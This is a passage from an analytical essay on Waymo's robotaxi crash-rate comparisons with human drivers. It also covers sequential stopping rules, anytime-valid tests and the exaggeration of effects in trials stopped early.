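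The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is an attempt by researchers to agree on how to compare automated vehicles' crash records with human ones. A central recommendation is to match the two sets of data as closely as possible on what counts as a crash, where the driving took place and how fully crashes are reported. Another is to give crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes, because the same gain in miles between crashes can mean different drops in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

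Waymo has published an assessment of its methods against the checklist. This shows care, but it isn't independent review, because Waymo's own safety researchers helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of IIHS. An analyst who follows every recommendation can still choose among several defensible benchmarks.

Both Waymo and IIHS count the fleet's crashes from reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the 2021 rule that requires companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. The rule covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. Its third amendment, effective 16 June 2025, raised the threshold for crashes without injuries. A company must now report one if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. No crash data for human drivers follow these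 criteria, so Waymo dropped its property-damage comparison. Companies must still report crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, though Waymo publishes its own voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without mileage they couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company.

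### What the Insurance Institute did

Waymo makes the human and robotaxi crash data comparable by adding the injury crashes that people fail to report. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. These described 977 separate incidents. Many records were updates or duplicates, because a parent company and a contractor might each have to file on the same crash. The researchers excluded 239 incidents that took place off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two with accounts too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

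For each of these, they read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They rated 80 crashes reportable and 79 "maybe," and counted the maybes as reportable.

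Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers had about 900,000 over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Dividing the fleet's rate by the human rate gives a rate ratio of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a true reduction of less than 60%.

That interval doesn't cover errors of judgment, but the study contains enough detail to test their possible effect. If only the 25 definite cases counted, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate. The researchers rejected another 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. About 139 of those, or 45%, would have to be reportable for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Across all companies, 16% of rejected crashes involved the police. Adding back that share of the 308 would still leave Waymo's rate 44% below the human rate.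 The judgments considerably affect the size of Waymo's advantage, but they seem unlikely to have created it.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, based on 14 crashes. Another 7 crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no injuries confirmed in the report. Counting all 7 as injury crashes would reduce the difference to about 72%. Cyclists were the only group for which Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. It was 19% higher, but based on only 3 crashes. Waymo's later, much larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists than the human rate would predict.

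The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With so little driving, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate there was 84% below its own benchmark.

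IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the results showed that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers." This is stronger support than another Waymo paper would be, since IIHS paid for the study and its own staff judged the crashes. But Waymo supplied both the mileage and the written accounts, so the study is not fully independent.

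### Why the San Francisco figures disagree

Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The first figure is more than five times the second, although both seem to describe the same city.

Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported injuries and IIHS doesn't. The table shows Waymo's benchmark without that correction for each city both groups studied.

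| City | Waymo's benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | Same benchmark without the 32% correction | IIHS's human rate | Waymo's reduction, by its own method | Waymo's reduction, by IIHS's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 84% | 100% (no crashes) |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |

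In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost all of the difference. That agreement is partly luck, because the two methods still cover different areas and years, but it suggests that neither group made a basic arithmetic error. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times as high, so something about that city must explain the rest.

The units don't explain it, since IIHS counted each driver in a crash, which is close to counting crashed vehicles. The years explain only a little of it. IIHS averaged 2022 to 2024, and its San Francisco rate for 2022 alone was 1.39. The rate fell in 2024 because the recorded mileage jumped 29%, which the researchers suspect may be a data error.

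Gaps in the California records could have lowered IIHS's figure. Many crashes had no coordinates, so the researchers matched them to the area by place name. Where the road type was missing, they used the road's name to judge whether it was a freeway, and treated names beginning with "SR" (state route) as likely freeways. If some of those routes are ordinary streets, the figure leaves out their crashes but still includes their miles. But the researchers used the same procedure in Los Angeles, where the two benchmarks nearly agree.

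That leaves geography, which seems the most likely main cause. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco itself during their study. Waymo uses county records and gives extra weight to the busiest cells. Crowded city streets could well have several times as many injury crashes per mile as the surrounding suburbs. Still, a factor of about three is a lot to attribute to location, and the published totals can't confirm it. Someone could check this by using Waymo's cell data to recalculate the human rate over the wider area.

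The answer matters because San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result. The city accounts for 30% of the company's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. If we replaced Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with IIHS's rate for the wider area, after the usual upward correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 71%.

Waymo's rate is 47% lower than the human rate even in the least favorable pairing of the two sources. Its San Francisco rate of 0.67 includes every alleged injury, while IIHS's human rate of 1.27 includes only injuries that police recorded, across a region with many quieter streets. Comparison with drivers who had easier streets on average probably also explains why Waymo's San Francisco result looked comparatively weak in IIHS's count of police-reportable crashes. Waymo had 25 of these crashes there, and the regional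 human rate predicts about 38. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

### Newer cars and attentive drivers

Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, teenagers and people in twenty-year-old cars. This is the right comparison for learning what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mile of driving, but it is less useful for deciding between robotaxis and some other way of making driving safer.

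Newer cars have better safety features, so some of Waymo's advantage might come from the vehicle rather than the software. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to examine this using liability claims, and Waymo reports the results. An early study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and added a separate comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the newer human-driven cars. For property-damage claims, the reductions were 88% and 86%, respectively.

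These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims per mile than cars in general, so vehicle age explains very little of Waymo's record. Claims are also a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. But they depend partly on blame, so a study of liability claims will tend to leave out crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo. Those crashes make up much of what remains in Waymo's crash counts.

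A sober driver who is watching the road would be a harder standard than the average human driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), when it tests in simulation how well its software avoids collisions. There is no equivalent crash rate for these drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The same person may watch the road for one mile and look at a phone for the next. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate but caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe."

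Simulation can also test how the software would have handled crashes that human drivers had. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash and 82% in the role of the other driver. This compares the software with human drivers in the same situations, which no crash-rate comparison can do. But it can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause, because it starts from crashes that human drivers had.

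### New York's professional drivers

Robotaxis mostly compete with taxis, Uber and Lyft, so professional drivers are arguably the proper benchmark. A transportation research program at Hunter College, led by former New York traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, made that argument with the advocacy group Open Plans in July 2026. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles, but 1.5 times their rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes. The researchers also described for-hire vehicles as 14 times safer than the average New York driver. The headlines were about the serious-crash claim.

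The opinion magazine City Journal published the underlying numbers. Waymo had 3 such crashes in 220 million miles nationwide since 2020, a rate of 0.014 per million miles. New York's for-hire vehicles had 16 in 1.75 billion miles during 2025, a rate of 0.009. Waymo's rate was therefore about 1.5 times as high. But if the two fleets were equally dangerous, Waymo would still have 3 or more of those 19 crashes about 36% of the time. The researchers' confidence intervals overlapped, and they acknowledged that limited mileage ruled out a firm conclusion.

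*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three crashes. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of stopped cars at 98 mph. The impact killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Without this crash, Waymo's rate would match that of New York's for-hire vehicles. But it would be unfair to exclude it without also excluding any of the 16 New York crashes in which the professional driver was blameless. The example shows that a single event could move the result from 50% worse to no difference.

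A more serious problem was that the two counts defined "serious injury" differently. In each of Waymo's three crashes, police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The New York count used the taxi regulator's category of "critical injury," which City Journal describes as one that threatens life or is likely to cause long-term disability. The magazine pointed out that New York traffic as a whole had about 13 fatal or serious crashes for every fatal one, under a broad definition of serious. The for-hire fleet had 16 fatal or serious crashes for every 15 fatal ones, which, taken literally, would mean that its drivers hardly ever injured anyone seriously without killing someone.

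City Journal then assumed that for-hire vehicles have the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as other traffic. That would give them about 190 serious or fatal crashes instead of 16, making Waymo's rate about an eighth of theirs. The assumption is rough, and the broad citywide definition may count some injuries that would not qualify for Waymo's total. But the assumption does explain how professional drivers could appear 14 times safer than average on serious crashes when, by the report's own figures, they had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other drivers.

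The researchers retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and in how its agencies define such crashes, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* In a revised report issued a few weeks after the original, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The 87% figure is very close to City Journal's estimate. Schwartz told Nessen that he still saw problems but expected robotaxis to eventually become clearly safer than professional drivers.

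The 1.5 figure should therefore play no part in a judgment about Waymo. Vital City, a New York policy journal, undersold the evidence when it later called the comparison with ride-hail drivers "still open" without mentioning the revised results, but there is good reason for some caution. Before the retraction, Waymo's spokesperson objected to applying the company's record in one place to another. The same objection applies to the revised figures, which still compare driving in places like Phoenix and San Francisco with driving in New York. Waymo's New York pilot can't resolve this problem because it involved eight cars with a person behind the wheel.

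A fair test would compare Waymo with Uber and Lyft drivers in the cities where all three operate, using one definition of serious injury. Waymo says the public data on those drivers' crashes and miles needed for that comparison across a range of outcomes do not exist. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends requiring robotaxi companies to make the comparison before they can get a license, but they could not do it properly unless the ride-hail companies also had to release their records.

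## Setting the bar when results are checked repeatedly

The third premise of Slotkin's argument is that the gap between Waymo and human drivers is too wide to be chance. Researchers usually check such a claim by calculating a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. This limits false positives to 5% when researchers run a single test on a finished set of data, but Waymo's totals keep growing.

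### Why extra looks produce false alarms

Suppose a drug does nothing. As patients' results come in, the gap between the two groups will still drift up and down by chance. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of finding a gap large enough to count as significant. Researchers who test five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result have about a 14% chance of a false positive. The chance is about 19% with ten tests and about 32% with fifty.

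Five separate experiments would carry a higher risk, a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Repeated looks at one trial add less risk because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. But the risk keeps rising with more looks, and someone who tested forever would be certain to eventually find a "significant" effect of a useless drug.

Every check of the results counts as a look, even if nobody publishes it. A company that checks its crash count every day and issues a press release in a good month has looked many times, though the public sees one result. Collecting more data because the early results were promising causes a similar problem. The FDA's E20 draft on adaptive trials warns that changing a trial's size in response to the early effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change.

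### Boundaries for a trial with a planned end

When results are checked repeatedly, statisticians require stronger evidence at each check than the usual 5% threshold does, so that the risk of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. They have proposed several ways of dividing that risk among the checks.

Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, the p-value must be below about 0.016 at one of them. This makes it fairly easy to stop early, but it makes the final test stricter. A final p-value of 0.03 would count as a failure, although it would have been a success if nobody had looked earlier.

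In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts extremely strict and then relaxes. At look k of five, the gap must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The threshold falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last, close to the 1.96 that an ordinary single test requires. Early results therefore stop the trial only if they are overwhelming, and the final analysis can detect a real effect almost as well as a single test could.

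The Haybittle-Peto rule, which John Haybittle suggested in 1971 and Richard Peto and colleagues took up in 1976, is simpler. It requires a p-value below 0.001 to stop a trial at any interim look and leaves the final test at roughly the usual 5% level. A committee can apply it without much calculation, and an extra interim look raises the overall false-positive rate only slightly.

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, which is hard to arrange when committee members have to coordinate their schedules. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets treated the 5% as a budget. The researchers decide in advance how much of it they may spend by the time any given fraction of the data is in. If the committee meets early or adds a meeting, the statistician calculates the threshold from the fraction reached and the amount already spent. A common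 schedule, modeled on O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, spends about 0.0001 percentage points on the first fifth of the data and less than one percentage point in total by the time three-fifths are in.

The table gives the threshold that a result's p-value must fall below at each of five evenly spaced looks. All thresholds are two-sided, meaning they allow for a chance gap in either direction.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Lan-DeMets, O'Brien-Fleming type | Haybittle-Peto |
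|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 | 0.0074 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.05 |

At the first look, Pocock's threshold is about 3,000 times easier to meet than O'Brien and Fleming's. Both keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, so the choice between them depends on how willing researchers are to stop on little data. Researchers have good reason to be reluctant, because early results are the most likely to exaggerate a benefit.

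### Why harm needs less proof, and why committees can overrule a boundary

Current regulatory guidance doesn't prescribe any of these boundaries. The E20 draft from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, calls for researchers to set a boundary in advance that controls false positives. It says that stopping for benefit typically takes "highly persuasive results," in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. Strong evidence doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a large enough trial can provide strong evidence of a benefit too small to be useful.

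Neither of the two main documents was final as of mid-2026. The council endorsed E20 for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA issued it as a draft that September. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected to how much justification it asks for when planning an adaptive trial. The FDA's 2006 guidance on monitoring committees remains in effect until the agency finalizes its 2024 draft.

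Boundaries for harm are usually looser than boundaries for benefit, although CAST used matching ones. Repeated looks produce false alarms about harm just as they do about benefit, so choosing a looser boundary means accepting more of them. This makes sense because stopping for a false benefit may put a useless drug into general use. If the harm is false, stopping loses a drug that might have worked, but it spares volunteers from taking something that appears to be killing people, and they did not agree to stay on a drug until its dangers were beyond doubt.

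The FDA's committee draft allows an exception when a drug seems to be working on its main endpoint but a worrying trend appears in some other outcome. It may then be right to continue the trial until the harm is clearer, because doctors will need to weigh the harm against the benefit. For the same reason, the draft recommends that a committee reviewing harms also see the evidence of benefit.

Committees treat boundaries as guides because a boundary covers one outcome and they have to consider several. They may doubt the quality of the data, see a safety problem, or know about a related trial that has just reported. Continuing a trial after a result crosses the benefit boundary doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but if the committee stops and declares success without a crossing, that rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%. E20 recommends also making futility rules nonbinding, so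 that a committee can continue an unpromising trial without invalidating a later success.

### A test for a fleet that never finishes

Most of these methods require a figure for how much data the trial will eventually have. The first of five looks, for example, means that a fifth of the data has been collected. A robotaxi fleet has no planned total mileage, so this fraction can't be calculated.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem in munitions inspection, where he wanted inspectors to test items one at a time and stop as soon as the answer was clear. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, such as "this batch is acceptable" and "this batch is defective." After each item, the inspector divides the probability of the results so far under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. Testing stops when the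 ratio is high enough to accept the first hypothesis or low enough to accept the second.

Anytime-valid tests keep Wald's ratio but drop the requirement to reach a verdict. Their error rate holds however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. For crashes, the calculation is:

**evidence = r^x · exp((1 − r)E)**

Here x is the number of crashes the fleet had, and E is the number expected from the human benchmark over the same miles. The analyst chooses r, the rate ratio under the alternative hypothesis. Setting r to 0.5 compares the hypothesis that the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers with the hypothesis that it crashes as often as they do. If the evidence value is 20 or more, the analyst can reject the second hypothesis at the 5% level.

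The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If a fleet is expected to have E crashes, the probability of exactly x is E^x · exp(−E) / x!. If it is expected to have only rE, the probability is (rE)^x · exp(−rE) / x!. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels E^x and x!, which leaves the formula above.

With r at 0.5, each crash halves the evidence, and each stretch of driving in which human drivers would have had one crash multiplies it by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. For a fleet no safer than human drivers, the gains and losses balance on average, as they would for a gambler who brings $1 to a fair casino. No matter when such gamblers choose to leave, their average holding stays at $1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach $20. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. If the fleet is worse than human drivers, its chance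 of ever reaching 20 is lower still.

A fleet with no crashes passes this test once the benchmark predicts 6.0 crashes for the distance driven, and each crash raises that requirement by about 1.4. With three crashes, the requirement is 10.2 predicted crashes, compared with 7.8 for a single test at a date fixed in advance with the same 5% risk. In this example, being able to check at any time requires about 30% more driving. That seems reasonable when nobody can say how many times the results have been checked.

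The analyst must choose r before seeing the results, since picking the value that gives the largest number would bring back the original problem. An analyst unsure which value to use can name several in advance and average the results, which is also valid. The threshold of 20 allows a 5% chance of falsely finding a benefit, whereas the trial boundaries in the table split their 5% between falsely finding benefit and falsely finding harm, so a test equally strict about benefit would need a threshold of 40. Someone who tests four outcomes and cites whichever passes should multiply the threshold by four.

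The formula treats E as exact, although E is itself an estimate. The random error this ignores is small, because nearly all of the random uncertainty comes from the fleet's small number of crashes. Waymo's fleet, for example, had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. The margin of error on its comparison with human drivers hardly changes once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, and the real benchmark covers billions.

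### Waymo at 7.1 million miles

Waymo's December 2023 comparison is a good test case because the counts are small enough to check by hand. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers all 7.14 million rider-only miles the company's cars drove through October 2023, about three-quarters of them in Phoenix and nearly all the rest in San Francisco. The cars had three crashes with a reported injury, all minor. At the human benchmark rate of 2.78 per million miles, there would have been about 19.8. Waymo (2023) announced the result as an 85% reduction.

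If Waymo's true rate had equaled the benchmark, the probability of three or fewer injury crashes would have been exp(−19.8) × (1 + 19.8 + 19.8²/2 + 19.8³/6), or about 3.8 in a million. The thresholds in the table allow for differences in either direction, so we double this to 7.6 in a million to compare it with them.

This is far below the Haybittle-Peto threshold of 1,000 in a million, and it also passes Pocock's rule. It narrowly misses O'Brien and Fleming's threshold for the first of five looks, which is 5 in a million.

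That miss means little, because Waymo had no plan for how many looks to take, and treating this as the first of five is arbitrary. Five looks implies a plan to drive about 36 million miles and then stop. If the plan had been four looks over 29 million miles, the first threshold would have been 51 in a million, and Waymo would have passed. If the plan had been to drive the 271 million miles that Waymo had reached by June 2026, 7.1 million miles would have been less than 3% of the data, and the threshold would have been so strict that even a record with no injury crashes could not have met it.

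*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, had already examined the first million miles and found no reported injuries. At the benchmark rate used later, human drivers would have had about 2.8 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than them would have had none about 6% of the time. The evidence value from these miles was only about 4.

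At 7.1 million miles, the anytime-valid test gives 0.5³ × exp(0.5 × 19.8), or about 2,500. This means Waymo's record was about 2,500 times more probable if its cars crashed half as often as human drivers than if they crashed equally often. The result is far above the threshold of 20, and calculating it didn't require deciding how many times to look at the data. Values of r from 0.2 to 0.8 also pass, though the result ranges from about 60,000 at r = 0.2 to about 27 at r = 0.8.

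The count rose from three to four in the version that a journal accepted in 2024. Kusano and colleagues added a Phoenix crash whose federal report listed the severity as "unknown," although the written account described someone going to the hospital. With four crashes and a benchmark of 2.80, the reduction became 80%. Reclassifying that one crash made the two-sided p-value more than four times as large, at about 34 in a million, and the evidence value fell to about 1,400. The conclusion still holds.

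The extra crash mattered more in the Phoenix-only results. The first version reported a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes there, and the second did not, because the upper end of its 95% confidence interval reached a rate ratio of 1.01. But the code printed with the paper halves the 5% error rate twice, so its "95%" intervals are really 97.5% intervals. An ordinary 95% interval would have ended at about 0.91, which counts as significant. The evidence formula gives about 16 for Phoenix, just short of 20. Whether or not the result counts as significant, the Phoenix data were probably only suggestive and needed more miles.

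### What a small p-value leaves out

This kind of test checks whether luck could explain the gap between x and E, assuming E is correct. If E is too high, the test will show strong evidence for a benefit that is partly or wholly due to that error.

San Francisco supplied a quarter of the 7.14 million miles but nearly half of the expected crashes, and its benchmark is the one that differs so much between Waymo and IIHS. Using IIHS's rate for the wider region, with the usual correction for unreported injuries, lowers the expected number of crashes from 19.8 to about 13.4. The evidence value then drops from 2,500 to about 100, even though Waymo's crash count stays at three.

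An analyst can build a margin for such errors into the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving functions. The example, which concerns automatic emergency braking, estimates how far people drive between rear-end collisions by dividing total miles by total collisions. It suggests using the highest plausible mileage and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes human drivers look as safe as the data allow. The developer can then apply a safety factor to make the target even stricter.

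With a safety factor of two, Waymo's expected 19.8 injury crashes become 9.9, and the evidence value is about 18. The 2023 data were therefore convincing evidence that Waymo beat the benchmark, but not quite enough to establish that it would still have done so if the benchmark were twice as high as it should have been. Testing whether Waymo's true reduction was more than half gives the same result, because both tests replace E with E/2.

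The formula assumes that events are independent, that they don't happen simultaneously, and that their expected number is proportional to the distance driven, as Betschinske and colleagues note about the standard's use of the Poisson distribution. A software fault that hit many cars on the same day would violate the first two assumptions. If a fleet's crashes tended to come in rare clusters, a long period without crashes would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies, because such periods would be normal between clusters.

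At the benchmark rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced just over 1,000 injury crashes. With that many expected crashes, a reduction of only 10% would give a p-value slightly above 0.001, but bias in the benchmark could easily produce a gap of that size. The p-value for injury crashes therefore adds almost no information now, and arguments about Waymo's record should mostly be about the benchmark.

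### When Waymo reports an outcome

Waymo has a rule about when to publish, but it works differently from a stopping boundary. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and evaluates an outcome when "previously completed power analyses indicate that significance may be detected." A power analysis calculates how much data a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. After the evaluation, Waymo posts the findings on its data hub and in journals.

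The 7.1-million-mile study followed this approach and rightly made no claim about serious injuries. At the current benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.5 serious-injury crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 22% chance of having no such crashes, so even a record of zero would have been very little evidence that the fleet was safer.

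The rule gives some protection against opportunism, because if mileage decides when an outcome first appears, Waymo can't hold a result back until a month when it looks favorable. Publishing the benchmark beforehand also makes it harder to adjust the comparison to suit the crash data. An outsider can't fully check this without the dated power analyses. Those analyses also depend on the size of benefit they assume, and a company that watches its own crashes every day will have some idea of the actual benefit.

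But a power analysis addresses the risk of missing a real benefit. It doesn't limit the risk of finding a false one, and it applies only to the first look. Waymo then updates each comparison, with a new 95% confidence interval, whenever new federal crash data come out. The hub mentions no correction for these repeated looks. Its charts also cover four outcomes, both overall and in up to five cities, and each interval carries its own risk of error.

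This omission does not matter for the headline results. Through June 2026, Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injury or worse, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. With r at 0.5, the evidence value is roughly 490 billion. It would still be about 250,000 if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be. No plausible number of looks, outcomes or choice of release dates could produce that by luck, so Slotkin's third premise holds for injury crashes and for serious ones. Waymo could add the evidence value to each release with little effort. It would be most useful for newer cities and rarer outcomes, where the counts are still small enough for luck to matter.

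### An alarm for harm

The same formula can be used to detect a rise in the crash rate. Setting r at 2 tests whether crashes are happening at twice the expected rate rather than at the expected rate, so each crash now doubles the evidence and each uneventful stretch reduces it. In line with medical practice, a regulator could act on weaker evidence, perhaps at a threshold of 10 instead of 20, if the action were a review or a temporary pause.

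The choice of E matters more than the threshold. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a faulty update tripled that rate to about 2.0, the cars would still be 47% below the human benchmark, so an alarm that compared them with human drivers would not go off. If E were calculated from Waymo's own past rate instead, it would typically reach 20 after about 4 million miles, which would take a couple of weeks at most, since Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. A small operator that drives a few hundred thousand miles a month could wait a year for the same signal and would have to rely on reviewing individual crashes until then.

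## Correcting for exaggeration in early results

Slotkin's fourth premise, that the true benefit is close to the reported one, doesn't follow from passing a stopping boundary. A boundary limits how often a useless treatment passes, but a useful treatment can pass with a result far better than its real effect. In a small study, it may be able to pass only with an exaggerated result, because only a very large apparent benefit will produce a small enough p-value. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

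### Why striking early results tend to shrink

Suppose a drug that prevents 20% of deaths is tested in 1,000 identical trials, each with half its patients on a placebo. Each trial's committee looks at the data once, after 50 deaths, and stops the trial if the p-value is below 0.001. The drug group would typically have about 22 of those deaths, but the trial can stop only if the drug group has 13 or fewer, a reduction of at least 65%. Every trial that stops therefore reports more than three times the true benefit.

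The table repeats the calculation for later looks. The figures come from the binomial distribution, so a computer simulation would scatter slightly around them.

| Deaths when the committee looks | Trials that stop, out of 1,000 | Smallest reduction that can stop a trial | Average reduction in trials that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 200 | about 40 | 39% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 580 | 19% | 23% |

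With 1,000 deaths, chance affects the split much less, and the drug's real effect alone is enough to stop most of the trials, so the exaggeration nearly disappears.

The luck also cancels out across all 1,000 trials. When the look comes at 200 deaths, the reduction averages 42% in the trials that stop and about 19% in the other 960 or so, and the overall average is close to the true 20%. But a doctor who reads about one stopped trial sees a result from the group that averages 42%.

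### How much truncated trials exaggerate

Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, found 143 truncated trials, meaning trials stopped earlier than planned because of apparent benefit, in the medical literature up to November 2004. The median trial had stopped after 66 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and reported a 47% reduction in risk. Trials with fewer events reported larger benefits. Only 14 of the 143 reported an estimate adjusted for the early stop. The AZT board acted on 17 deaths, which would put that trial in the bottom quarter of the group by number of events.

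A review of truncated trials alone can't separate exaggeration from real success, because trials of unusually effective treatments also stop early. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) therefore compared 91 truncated trials with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 medical questions but had not stopped early. Specialists chose the matching trials without seeing their results.

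For each question, the researchers calculated the relative risk, which is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, in the trials that stopped early and in those that did not. They then divided the first figure by the second. The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. At that ratio, if the trials that did not stop early showed a 20% reduction in risk, the truncated trials would show about 43% on average. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

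The large gaps occurred in truncated trials with fewer than 500 events. After the researchers adjusted for the number of events, whether a trial had used a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. This fits the imaginary trials above, which all followed a strict rule.

### The dispute over Bassler's comparison

JAMA, the journal that published the comparison, printed four critical letters in July 2010. Berry, Carlin and Connor wrote that the study contained a logical error. Trials end up in the "stopped early" group because their results are good, so finding better results in that group is like sorting patients by outcome and then reporting that one group did better. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, and that it makes no sense to speak of bias in a subset of results selected for being high. They argued that readers should average all the trials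 of a treatment, and that leaving out the ones stopped early would itself create bias.

The imaginary trials test the first objection. With 200 deaths, the relative risk averages 0.58 in the trials that stop and 0.81 in the rest, for a ratio of 0.72. This is close to 0.71 by coincidence, since other assumptions would give other ratios. But it shows that the critics were right about the arithmetic, because a gap of this size can appear even when every trial tests the same drug fairly. The drug's true relative risk is 0.80, however, so almost the whole gap comes from the stopped trials overstating the drug's benefit, and hardly any from the others understating it.

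In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori conceded that their main comparison might slightly overstate the problem. They pointed to a second comparison, between truncated trials and all trials on the same question, including the truncated ones. That method, which Goodman had earlier endorsed, gave a ratio of 0.85. They also doubted that averaging would correct the error in practice, because an apparent success can discourage further trials.

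In another letter, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute defended three cancer trials in the review. For the trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, they showed that two of the three comparison trials had enrolled patients with a different stage of the disease, which is a fair criticism of that match. According to the reply, the ratio for all cancer and blood-disease trials was still 0.75. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that truncated trials tend to overestimate benefits, but thought the estimates should be adjusted. They saw serious ethical problems in continuing to randomize patients merely to measure a life-saving effect more precisely.

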